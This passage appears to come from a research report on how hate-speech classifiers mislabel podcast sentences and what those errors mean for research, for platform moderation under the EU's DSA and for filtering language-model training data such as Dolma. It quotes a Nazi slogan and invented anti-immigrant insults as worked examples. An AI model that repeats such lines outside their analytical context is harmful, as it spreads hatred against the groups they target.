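Balci and colleagues conclude that Rumble's podcasts lean right, while YouTube's are mostly about apolitical subjects such as sport, cars and music. When they adjusted for apolitical talk, the sentences in Rumble's main topics had a similarity score of at least 0.75 with sentences from right-wing shows and at least 0.47 with sentences from left-wing shows.

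This kind of result can hold even if the software mislabels many individual sentences. If it put a few hundred sentences about vaccines under the wrong topic, vaccines would still be among the most common topics on Rumble.

However, the method identifies the topics people discuss but not their opinions of them. Half of Rumble's leading topics were also leading topics on left-wing shows, and a left-wing and a right-wing host can both spend an hour on abortion while disagreeing completely. The videos' images are also ambiguous. Joe Biden was the most widespread visual subject, appearing on 34% of Rumble channels, but Balci and colleagues suggest that hosts show Democratic politicians to criticize them. The team did not analyse sentiment, so the results can't show whether a discussion of the border was hostile to immigrants.

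*iDRAMA-rumble-2024* (Balci, Patel and colleagues, 2024) could still help with the missing accuracy test. It provides transcripts and speaker timings for 6,735 Rumble podcast videos, totalling 5,612 hours, including 576 videos from *The Dan Bongino Show* and others from Andrew Tate's channel. It doesn't include hate labels, but researchers can request the original audio and video. A team could draw sentences at random, listen to each one in context and label it, then compare those labels with a classifier's.

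### What the labels can be used for without known error rates

The safest use of the labels is to find passages to read. A flagged sentence is more likely to be misogynistic than a random sentence from the same show, by a factor equal to recall divided by the share of sentences flagged. For Tate, with 4.6% of sentences flagged and an assumed recall of 70%, the factor is 0.70 / 0.046, or about 15. With a recall of 40%, it is almost nine. The calculation doesn't require a separate estimate of the false positive rate because the flagged share already includes false flags.

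If a classifier had 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate, about 58 of every 100 sentences it flagged in Tate's show would be misogynistic, compared with about four in 100 random sentences. For Fuentes, the figures would be about 32 and one. A researcher can discard the false flags after checking the recording, so they take time but don't distort the findings. The remaining passages will still overrepresent whatever the classifier detects best, which is probably open insults, and the researcher can't claim to have found everything.

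A flag is also more useful for locating part of a conversation than for locating an exact turning point. Rizwan and colleagues asked three annotators to mark where the tone, topic or toxicity shifted in 200 highly toxic chains. On right-leaning shows, the annotators marked 614 different points, but a majority agreed on only 266. GPT-4o Audio, given the recording, the transcript and Perspective's scores, found about two-thirds of the agreed points, and about two-thirds of its predictions were correct. Both figures allow a margin of four segments, which can amount to several minutes.

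Ranking shows is riskier because it depends on the classifier making similar errors on each of them. The gap between Tate's 4.6% and McInnes's 4.5% is too small to interpret, since a difference of about 0.1 percentage points in their false positive rates could produce it. Large gaps are safer to interpret. If a classifier flagged 10% of one show and 1% of another, false positives could explain the whole difference only if they were about nine percentage points more common on the first show. That could happen if the first show spent much of its time quoting extremists, but a researcher who read a sample of the flagged sentences would soon notice.

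Labels can also help to date a sudden change, such as a spike in the week of Butker's speech, because someone can read the flagged sentences and see whether the hosts were attacking women or quoting him. Slow trends are much harder to check. A show's flagged share could fall gradually because the hosts adopted new code words, and reading the flagged sentences wouldn't reveal those words because the classifier would have missed the sentences that contain them.

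## What labelling errors do in content moderation

The harm a labelling error does in moderation depends on what the platform does with the flag and whether anyone finds the mistake afterwards. A researcher who finds that a flagged sentence is harmless can discard it, but a platform may already have removed the episode containing it.

### How platforms review long recordings

Spotify and YouTube use software to find suspect recordings and people to judge many of them. Both describe this in their reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, but neither describes labelling podcasts sentence by sentence.

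Spotify's rules forbid inciting hatred against people because of protected characteristics. Its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) lists keyword searches and machine-learning models that analyse text, images, audio and video. In its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026), Spotify accepts that software may act alone in some high-confidence cases but calls human review an important safeguard for judging context. Spotify can remove an episode, make it harder to find, stop it from earning money, add an advisory label or block it in one country. The figures in these reports exclude licensed shows and Spotify's own productions, so they may omit some of the largest podcasts.

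YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video every minute. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), software is the first to detect the vast majority of the material that YouTube reviews and acts on. The software sends some videos to human reviewers and removes or restricts others automatically. Google concedes that algorithms can't always tell hate speech from provocative comedy.

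Google also makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. A sentence-level classifier can't apply these, because a single sentence seldom reveals the purpose of a whole recording. Spotify's reports mention context but don't list similar exceptions.

### A quoted slogan and an hour of hints

Suppose a historian reads out the slogan "The Jews are our misfortune" in a podcast about Nazi propaganda, and the classifier flags the sentence. If the platform automatically removes the episode, the historian has to appeal. A reviewer then hears the slogan in context and restores the episode, which may have been offline for days.

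If the flag goes to a reviewer first, the reviewer can catch the mistake with about a minute of listening. But a reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence has no more information than the classifier and may repeat its error.

Suppose another host spends an hour suggesting that "they" control the banks, the newspapers and the border, without using a slur or naming a group. No sentence scores above the threshold, so the software never sends the episode for review. A listener can report it, but the reviewer gets an hour of audio with no timestamp. Any few minutes could pass for vague political complaint, so a reviewer who listens to only a sample might reasonably reject the report.

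Listeners can also appeal. On Spotify for Creators, its service for podcasters, Spotify received 270 appeals under its content rules from "claimants" (presumably people who had reported something) and 45 from creators between February and December 2024. The report doesn't show how many of these appeals concerned hate or how many succeeded.

### How accurate a label each remedy needs

Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct flag and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on flags does more good than harm if:

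precision > C / (B + C)

If wrongly removing an episode does nine times as much harm as rightly removing one does good, more than 90% of removals have to be correct for removal to do more good than harm. Sending flags to a reviewer requires far lower precision. If a false flag wastes one minute of the reviewer's time and finding a hateful passage is worth 19 minutes of it, any precision above 5% is enough. People will disagree about the size of these harms and benefits, but a threshold that suits one remedy can be wrong for another.

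| Remedy | What the platform needs to know | Effect on the historian | Effect on the hinting host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the episode | Whether the whole episode breaks the rules | Loses the episode unless an appeal succeeds | None |
| Mute a passage | Where the hateful words start and end | Loses the quotation under discussion | None |
| Limit the show's reach | Whether the show often breaks the rules | Loses listeners, perhaps without noticing | None |
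| Send a timestamp to a reviewer | Roughly where to listen | None, if the reviewer hears the context | None |

Removal is the riskiest use of a sentence label, because one wrong label can take down thousands of harmless sentences. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would falsely flag at least one sentence in most long harmless episodes. A platform could require several flags before removing anything. This would protect episodes with one or two scattered errors, but not the historian's lecture if she repeated the slogan throughout.

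Muting only the hateful passages would preserve most of the episode, but it requires knowing where each passage starts and ends, which models struggled to identify in the HateClipSeg videos. Neither Spotify nor Google lists muting among its measures against hateful speech.

A platform might accept more labelling errors when it limits reach than when it removes content, because limiting reach does less damage. But these errors can be harder to discover, since a podcaster may not know why the audience shrank. The DSA addresses this by requiring platforms to give a statement of reasons for such restrictions. On Spotify for Creators, 2.7% of user reports in 2024 led to limits on discoverability and 4.7% to removal.

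Labelling errors matter least when a label is used only as a timestamp, to find where to listen. Listening to a minute of audio around each of the 56 flags in the episode worked through earlier would take 56 minutes, compared with more than two and a half hours for the whole episode.

Even with that saving, reviewers could not check everything. YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. If all of it were speech flagged at the same rate, reviewers would have to listen to roughly 270,000 hours a day. A large platform therefore has to raise its flagging threshold until its staff can review every flag, and each increase lets more hateful speech through.

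### Matching the response to the speech

Removal is also a crude response to hate that varies in severity. *When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026) argues for graduated responses in proportion to the violation, drawing on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's criticism of moderation that considers only removal. It proposes separate labels for why somebody produced hate speech and what harm it could do. A threat meant to frighten people could then lead to a stronger response than an ignorant remark.

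Three trained annotators labelled 3,296 hateful posts from X, choosing from seven possible intents, such as trolling or ideological expression, and eight possible impacts, such as psychological harm or incitement to violence. A post could have several of each. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.74 for intent and 0.79 for impact.

The best fine-tuned models reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 for intent and 0.83 for impact, while four large language models given the definitions reached at most 0.64 and 0.58. The large language models assigned too many labels to each post, which in a graduated system could make ordinary insults look like incitement.

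Every post in the collection was hateful, so these tests don't show how the labels would affect the historian. Intent could also be harder to judge on podcasts. Nick Fuentes's "joke" about punching a woman could count as trolling, ideological expression or both, and the choice might determine the penalty. Singhal and Joshi did not test whether matching remedies to these labels reduces harm or wrongful removals.

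### Different systems, different verdicts

Two platforms with the same written rule can treat the same sentence differently if they use different software. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences. The systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Perspective.

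The test set contained 958,500 hateful sentences, each combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, often followed by a call for hostility or harm. The groups ranged from races and religions to political camps and occupations. Because the phrases stayed the same across groups, differences in scores between groups showed how much the group's name affected the score. A separate set of positive and neutral sentences tested for false alarms.

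Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The systems generally agreed more about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about those based on education, class or special interests.

These gaps somewhat overstate how much the systems disagree about what to flag, because their scores don't share a scale. Perspective's score, for example, measures toxicity. But the thresholds also differed. Mistral's service appeared to flag anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a score of 0.5. The general models' thresholds also varied with the group under attack.

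The false-alarm test is closest to the historian's problem. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03 or less. Praise for the Klan may well break a platform's rules, so Mistral's high score isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the group's name alone caused the high score, the service could flag a documentary about the Klan from start to finish.

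Fasching and Lelkes did not compare the scores with human labels, so their results show that the systems disagree but not which is more accurate. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, they are now making that comparison. Their test sentences also came from templates and contained no coded language, and developers have since replaced several of the models. Still, a platform that changes its moderation software could change what hosts may say without changing its rules. Platforms that still use Perspective will soon have to replace it.

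### Giving a reason with each flag

A reviewer could correct mistakes faster if each flag came with a reason. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes such reasons for English, French and Greek text. They mainly want to help users understand and contest moderation decisions, but reviewers could use the explanations too.

The system checks a text in two ways. First, it searches for slurs and other derogatory words from a list compiled from Wiktionary, and uses a language model to judge whether each one is offensive in context. Second, a language model looks for attacks on people's identity that don't depend on those words. If both checks find hate, the model combines their explanations. The prompts instruct the model to treat quotations as non-hateful, which would help the historian but could also leave a host who quotes hate approvingly unflagged.

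Eighteen people from organizations concerned with hate speech and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets, and three of them judged each tweet. In English, the system using Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 92% precision and 89% recall. The vocabulary check alone found 29% of the hateful tweets, so a platform that relied on keywords would miss most hate of this kind, and presumably nearly all of it in the episode whose host speaks in hints.

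The test set was roughly half hateful, which implies a false positive rate of about 8%. If only 1% of a podcast's sentences were hateful, about nine in ten flags would be wrong at the same error rates.

The annotators also rated the explanations out of 5. English explanations scored 4.2 for content and 4.7 for fluency, and Greek ones 3.4 and 4.1. Explanations of false flags often contained irrelevant details, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. A hurried reviewer might accept a false flag because its explanation reads well. Liartis and colleagues didn't test whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions.

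For a podcast, the explanation should probably come with the audio from the minute before and after the flagged sentence. The historian's introduction to the slogan would then be available even if the written reason was wrong.

### What the law requires platforms to publish

According to the European Commission, the DSA has required online services since February 2024 to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large online platforms", which must report twice a year and break down accuracy by EU language. Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report* puts Apple Podcasts Subscriptions at under one million users, far below that threshold.

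At first, companies could choose how to measure errors. Spotify reported a "possible rate of error" of 0.28% for 2024, which is the share of automated or software-assisted actions that it reversed after an appeal. The figure covers all types of content and violations, with no separate rate for hate or podcasts.

It also omits most of the errors in the two examples. The historian's removal counts as an error only if she appeals and wins, and as a correct decision if she gives up. The hinting host isn't counted, because Spotify took no action that anyone could reverse.

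Google's figures for its shopping service show how the share of moderation actions overturned can mislead as a measure of accuracy. Users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of all actions. However, it overturned 71% of the decisions on which it completed an appeal. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so 71% is too high an estimate of the error rate for all decisions. The 0.05% figure is a minimum, since nobody checked the actions that users didn't appeal.

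In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook warned against using appeals as the only public measure of accuracy and asked the company to publish precision and recall, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

In the first half of 2025, YouTube had reviewers examine a random sample of views. They estimated that 0.14–0.15% of views in the second quarter were of videos that broke its rules, excluding spam. Unlike appeals, this method can detect violations that moderation missed, including the hinting host if a reviewer recognizes the hints. It doesn't count wrongful removals, and it combines hate with every other violation except spam. For Google Maps, people checked a random sample of all contributions and found that 88% of automated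 decisions were correct. A platform could check automated decisions on a random sample of podcast passages in the same way.

### Precision and recall under the new rules

A common template for DSA reports, in effect since July 2025, requires very large platforms to give accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports in this format were due by late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected the figures from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026).

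The last column of this table is calculated from the other three. Accuracy gives the total share of errors, while precision and recall determine the ratios of false flags and misses to correct flags. Together, the three figures imply what share of the items examined broke the rules, as long as they all describe the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
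|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, but violations were so rare that its accuracy still rounds to 100%. Almost everything in TikTok's calculation, by contrast, seems to have broken the rules. TikTok may have measured its software mainly on posts already under suspicion, which would leave out most violations that nobody had noticed.

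The platforms' scores therefore can't be compared directly. If only 1% of the items in X's calculation had broken the rules and its software had made errors at the same rates, precision would have been about 63% instead of 99.8%. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 89%.

YouTube's recall means that its software caught fewer than two in every 1,000 violations. This is hard to believe, because Google says that software first detects most of the material YouTube acts on. The figure may count only cases in which software acted without a human reviewer, but Trujillo and colleagues do not explain it.

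None of these figures is specific to hate speech or to audio. A platform could have high overall precision because its software recognizes spam and nudity well, even if most of its flags for hateful speech were wrong. The required breakdown by language wouldn't show this. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Researchers can't use the DSA's public database of individual moderation decisions to check the labels by relabelling the posts either, because it describes each decision without including the content. Facebook and Instagram also marked none of their database entries as fully automated, although their summary reports described extensive automated moderation.

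### Wrongful removal and missed hate

Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This figure lends some support to fears of wrongful removal, though it covers every kind of decision and so doesn't count wrongly removed speech. It should also be compared with the number of decisions made, since eight platforms submitted 630 million to the DSA database in six months. But many people never appeal, and an error rate that looks small across a platform can be high for historians, journalists and groups that discuss the hatred directed at them.

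Others worry more about the hate that remains online. Spotify had removed some 12,000 podcast episodes under its hate speech policy by September 2022, according to The Star's *Spotify is stepping up efforts to drive hateful content from its platform* (2022). A report by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had cited hateful material on the service. The number of removals doesn't show how many hateful episodes Spotify missed. A host who avoids slurs can reach regular listeners for hours every week without ever appearing in the platform's error statistics.

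Changing the threshold can't satisfy both groups. A lower threshold would flag more historians and might still miss the host who speaks in hints, because each sentence is harmless on its own. Raising it would leave more real hate online and spare only some historians, since an openly hateful slogan scores high even in a lecture. Letting reviewers hear the surrounding audio would help the historian without excusing anyone else. To catch the host, the platform would also need to examine longer passages or a show's record over many episodes.

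## What labelling errors do when training data are filtered

A podcaster may notice and appeal if a platform removes an episode. If a filter removes the same episode from a language model's training data, probably nobody will notice, because the original stays online and few developers publish that data.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from web pages. Before training, developers remove duplicates, spam and badly formatted pages. Some also run a hate or toxicity classifier over the rest, mainly to make the model less likely to produce toxic text, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dolma*.

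### Delete the sentence, delete the document or add a tag

Developers handle flagged text in different ways. Soldaini and colleagues deleted flagged sentences from Dolma, the training collection they built at the Allen Institute for AI. They also summarize what other developers have disclosed. OpenAI removed whole documents that broke its usage policies from GPT-4's training data. For PaLM 2, Google used Perspective to identify toxic text and added markers called control tokens to the text. Meta apparently left toxic text in Llama 2's data and dealt with it later in training.

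Deleting only the flagged sentences can change the meaning of a conversation, even though it seems the most precise option. In this invented podcast transcript, a guest objects to the host's views on immigrants.

| | Speaker | Sentence | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Host | "A country is a family, and a family decides who comes in." | No |
| 2 | Host | "Look what happened to the schools after they arrived." | No |
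| 3 | Host | "You can't teach people who don't want to learn." | No |
| 4 | Guest | "I've heard that all my life." | No |
| 5 | Guest | "It's the old lie that immigrants are lazy, stupid parasites." | Yes |
| 6 | Guest | "Nobody who calls immigrants vermin has looked at the exam results." | Yes |
| 7 | Host | "Well, people can see it for themselves." | No |

The classifier flags the guest because she repeats the insults she is rejecting. Perspective and the older BERT models made the same mistake on most such sentences in HateCheck. The classifier misses the host because he never says who "they" are. After the filter deletes sentences 5 and 6, the host's argument is intact, and the guest's "I've heard that all my life" now sounds like agreement. If the transcript has no speaker names, the exchange could read as one person's speech.

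Deleting the whole document would remove the host's argument too, but if a single flag is enough for deletion, many harmless long transcripts would also be lost. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per sentence, this rule would delete about 86% of harmless 2,000-sentence episodes, but only about 2% of harmless 20-sentence web pages. The developer could instead delete only documents in which a high share of sentences is flagged. That would spare most long harmless transcripts, but also those of hosts who speak in hints.

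Tagging keeps all seven sentences, and a later developer with a better classifier can replace the tags. Until then, the tags here would wrongly mark the guest's rebuttal as hateful and leave the host's argument unmarked, so a model might learn to associate hate with the people who object to it. A tag for the whole exchange could be more accurate, but only if the labeller considers all of it.

### Dolma's sentence filter

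Dolma contains about three trillion tokens of English text from web pages, Reddit, scientific papers, books, computer code and Wikipedia. Soldaini and colleagues published both the text and the filtering software, so outsiders can examine this filter in more detail than most.

The filter splits web pages and Reddit posts into sentences and scores each one with two FastText classifiers, one for "hate" and one for obscene or sexual toxic content. It deletes any sentence that scores above 0.4. FastText is a simple, very fast type of model, and the version used here relies on single words and pairs of adjacent words.

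The "hate" label is misleading. Soldaini and colleagues trained the classifier on a public set of comments that people had labelled as toxic, severely toxic, threatening, insulting, obscene or hateful towards an identity. They counted a comment as hate if it had any of these labels, unless its only label was "obscene". An ordinary personal insult would therefore be a training example of hate.

They chose the threshold after training small models on text filtered at 0.4, which removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004, which removed 29.1–34.9%. The stricter filter generally produced better models, but the team chose 0.4 because it needed enough text to reach its target size. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would probably have given similar results.

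The models' better test results don't show that the stricter filter was more accurate at finding hate. The eight tests covered subjects such as science and common sense, and none measured toxic output or the ability to recognize hate. A filter that deletes about a third of all text must also remove much that isn't toxic, and some of the gain could come from removing badly written pages.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how much the final filter removed. The main text gives 5.5–7.3%, but according to an appendix, the toxicity classifier marked 1.01% of the data for removal. If it deleted sentences at these rates, the filter would remove about 20 from a 2,000-sentence transcript at the lower figure and 110 to 146 at the higher ones. One passage also describes the team removing whole documents that contained toxic sentences, although the descriptions of the filter itself refer to deleting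 sentences.

Soldaini and colleagues don't report the classifiers' precision or recall. They did check for bias against national varieties of English by comparing the shares flagged in Reddit communities devoted to different places, which differed by less than five percentage points. The test is rough, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that most people in a community live in that place and that every community is equally toxic. It also doesn't measure how the classifiers treat minority dialects within a country or harmless sentences that name a group.

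Dolma separates some text from its context even when the filter deletes nothing. Its developers compared several ways of arranging Reddit discussions and got the best models by treating every comment as a separate document. Dolma can therefore include an angry reply without the remark it answers. The same loss of context changed people's labels in the experiments on comment threads.

### What its successors filter

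The institute's next models relied much less on Dolma's web pages. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's general web text came from another collection, DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the 10% of pages that a quality classifier ranks highest. Dolma supplied only specialist material such as scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a new collection, Dolma 3. Its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive pages and pages not in English. After removing duplicates, they had 9.7 billion documents, which they sorted into 24 topics and graded for quality. Their main description of these steps doesn't mention a hate or toxicity classifier.

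The quality classifier learned to recognize good text from sources that include explanations and chatbot conversations. Its grades are a poor measure of hate because it could give a high grade to a calm, well-written extremist essay and a low one to a rambling but harmless podcast.

An experiment with two other quality classifiers supports this concern. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) trained one classifier to prefer text like Wikipedia and another to prefer pages that Reddit users had recommended. They tested both on sentences from web pages that mention notable people.

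| Quality classifier | All sentences kept | Sentences flagged as harmful kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| Trained on recommended pages | 55% | 69.3% |

Both quality filters kept a larger share of the flagged sentences than of sentences in general. The flags came from word lists and toxicity classifiers, and some were presumably false. Even so, a developer who replaced a toxicity filter with one of these quality filters would keep most of the text the toxicity filter was meant to remove.

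### Extremist documents in Dolma

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist speech in a random sample of 200,000 Dolma documents. They asked four language models for a yes-or-no answer on whether each document met a definition of extremism, and repeated the task with three definitions.

- The UK government's definition, introduced earlier, also covers deliberately creating conditions in which others can destroy people's rights or overturn democracy.
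- J.M. Berger, who writes about extremism, defines it as the belief that a group's success or survival can never be separated from hostile action against an out-group. Hostile action can range from verbal attacks to genocide.
- The terrorism researcher Alex Schmid lists traits of extremist movements, such as intolerance, hostility to democracy and a willingness to use any means, including violence.

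A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then checked every document the others had returned and could accept it under any of the three definitions. The table shows how many documents each model returned, with the number GPT-4o mini accepted in brackets. In the last column, the models received all three definitions at once.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK government | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
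| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

The first count depends heavily on the choice of model. Under Berger's definition, Llama 3 returned more than four times as many documents as Gemma 4, but GPT-4o mini accepted only 21% of Llama's, compared with 58% of Gemma's. Llama was also inconsistent, returning more documents for Berger's definition alone than for all three together, which should be impossible if it applied the definitions correctly.

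The definition also affected which documents were returned, though differently across models. When given one definition at a time, three of the models returned more documents under Berger's definition than under any other, while Qwen 2.5 returned the fewest under Berger's. Gemma returned 301 documents under Berger's definition and 195 under the UK government's, with only 153 in common.

The second check removed much of this variation. Across the three separate definitions, the first counts differ by a factor of seven and the accepted counts by less than a factor of two. The accepted counts are therefore more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because GPT-4o mini could make the same mistake about documents from all four models.

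### Close reading of 30 texts

Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, closely read 30 of the documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had accepted, ten for each definition. She went through them on three different days to develop and check her categories.

| Category | UK government | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
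| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Violent or polarizing, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Not enough context to decide | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Presents extreme ideas as mainstream | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. None promoted jihadism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove jihadist material more strictly because governments list jihadist groups as terrorist organizations, but the absence of jihadist texts could also reflect which websites Dolma happened to include.

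The four news reports covered extremism or terrorism, and the harmless text criticized extremism and polarization. If a developer had deleted all 30 documents, one in six would have been a report on extremism or an objection to it. Two language models had accepted each of these five documents when given the full text, so context alone did not prevent the mistake.

The four undecided texts came from political discussions outside Europe and North America, and three of them appeared under Schmid's definition. If those three proved extremist, Schmid's would be the best of the three definitions at finding extremism in other regions, but if they didn't, it would produce the most false alarms about those regions. Ten texts per definition are too few to settle which definition works best.

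### One document in 2,000

Sixteen of the 30 texts, about half, were extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore estimate that the sample contains about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. They estimate that Dolma has about five billion documents that aren't computer code, so about 2.5 million of them would be extremist or hateful. If the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be 250,000.

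The sample of 30 is the weakest part of this calculation. The true share of extremist or hateful texts among the accepted documents could plausibly be from 36% to 70%. That would mean 78 to 152 such texts among the 217 documents that Gemma returned for the combined definitions and GPT-4o mini accepted, an overall rate of between one in 2,600 and one in 1,300.

This range excludes documents the models missed, because Nikolaev and Mattheis did not check the ones the models rejected. They describe their estimate as a lower bound. Their counts suggest that the models could have missed many documents. Under Berger's definition, GPT-4o mini accepted 286 of Llama's documents but only 176 of Gemma's, so Gemma must have missed at least 110 documents that GPT-4o mini accepted.

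A small random check of the rejected documents would not have helped much. If one rejected document in 2,000 were extremist, a person who read 1,000 of them would have a 61% chance of finding none. Reading documents that one model had accepted and another had rejected, along with some that all of them had rejected, would be more efficient.

### What had already passed the filter

Nikolaev and Mattheis don't discuss Dolma's toxicity filter, but if they sampled the published corpus, nearly all of their documents must have passed through it. Soldaini and colleagues applied the filter to web pages and Reddit posts, which make up about 99% of Dolma's documents other than code.

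The one-in-2,000 estimate therefore describes what remained after filtering. It doesn't give the filter's recall, because nobody knows how many extremist documents the filter removed or shortened. Some of the remaining documents may not be errors by the filter's own standard, since an extremist argument can run for pages without a threat or an insult. The six hate speech texts are stronger evidence of a weakness in the filter, because they openly express hatred of a group.

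The filter may also have deleted the worst sentences from these documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis describe the texts as long and not entirely coherent. Deleted sentences could be one reason for the incoherence, though some of the texts were discussions in which several people's posts had run together.

Researchers could compare the 16 extremist or hateful documents with the original web pages to see which sentences the filter removed, and whether they were attacks, quotations or objections. Dolma records the address of each page, and the originals are still available from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of them.

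Blocking extremist websites would not solve the problem either. The 16 documents came from 16 different sites, most of which contributed very few documents to the whole sample. Some were general message boards where the extremism appeared in the comments. One was an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. Blocking that archive would remove material that journalists published to expose extremists, but if it were kept, the training data could include the chats without the reason they were published.

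### Podcast and video transcripts in training data

Ruest and colleagues, who built ManoWhisper, say that transcripts of misogynistic podcasts are probably already in language models' training data. They point out that YouTube, Rumble and Spotify host many of these shows with automatic transcripts, which software can collect from the web. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they don't measure how many of these transcripts any training dataset contains.

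Published source lists don't settle whether training data include transcripts of extremist podcasts. Neither Dolma nor Dolma 3 lists podcast or video transcripts as a separate source, but the web pages in them could include some. Soldaini and colleagues note that the training data for OPT, an open model from Meta, included OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Developers have therefore used written versions of speech, but scripted dialogue doesn't show whether they have used extremist podcasts. Outsiders can't check many commercial models because the developers disclose little about their data.

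A transcript in a web archive can still be left out of a model's training data. Dolma's quality rules discard pages on which more than half the lines lack closing punctuation. Automatic captions often break mid-sentence or have no punctuation, so this rule could remove them before the toxicity filter had any effect. An edited transcript on a show's own website would be more likely to be kept.

ManoWhisper could help test its creators' conjecture. Researchers could search Dolma and Dolma 3 for long, distinctive passages from its transcripts, allowing for small differences between transcription programs. They would need to exclude copies from ManoWhisper's own website, which displays full transcripts and could become a source of training data if web crawlers can reach it.

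### What else the filters remove

Hate filters can also remove harmless text by or about the people they are supposed to protect. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues that linked the filtering of C4, a widely used collection of web text, to a loss of terms for vulnerable groups.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this kind of loss by measuring how many mentions of notable people several filters removed from about half a million English web documents. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of the mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries or related minorities, the figures were 0.7% for women and 0.3% for men. A list of forbidden words removed more text but had a similar bias, removing 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men.

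Not all of these deletions were mistakes. The Western women whose mentions the filters removed most often were pornographic actors, and a developer may want to exclude pornography. The deletions still change how the remaining text represents women. The study also counted only named people, so it doesn't show what happens to sentences about "Muslims", "my wife" or "the women who work here".

The choice of classifier affected which sentences were removed. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, the profanity-check tool flagged 2,155, and Perspective flagged just 459. Only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. Two developers who both report removing toxic text could therefore have deleted largely different sentences.

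### Keeping some toxic text

Even a filter that made no mistakes could make a model worse at recognizing hate, because the model may need examples of hate to learn from. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text to reduce toxic output also made models worse at classifying toxicity. A moderation system built on a heavily filtered model could therefore miss more hate speech.

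*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the effect of toxic training text by training versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on C4 mixed with different proportions of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. Detection of toxic statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. Scores on a broad knowledge test also improved when the share was moderate.

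The researchers also found that when the training data included 4chan posts, more of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, carried information that distinguished toxic text from harmless text.

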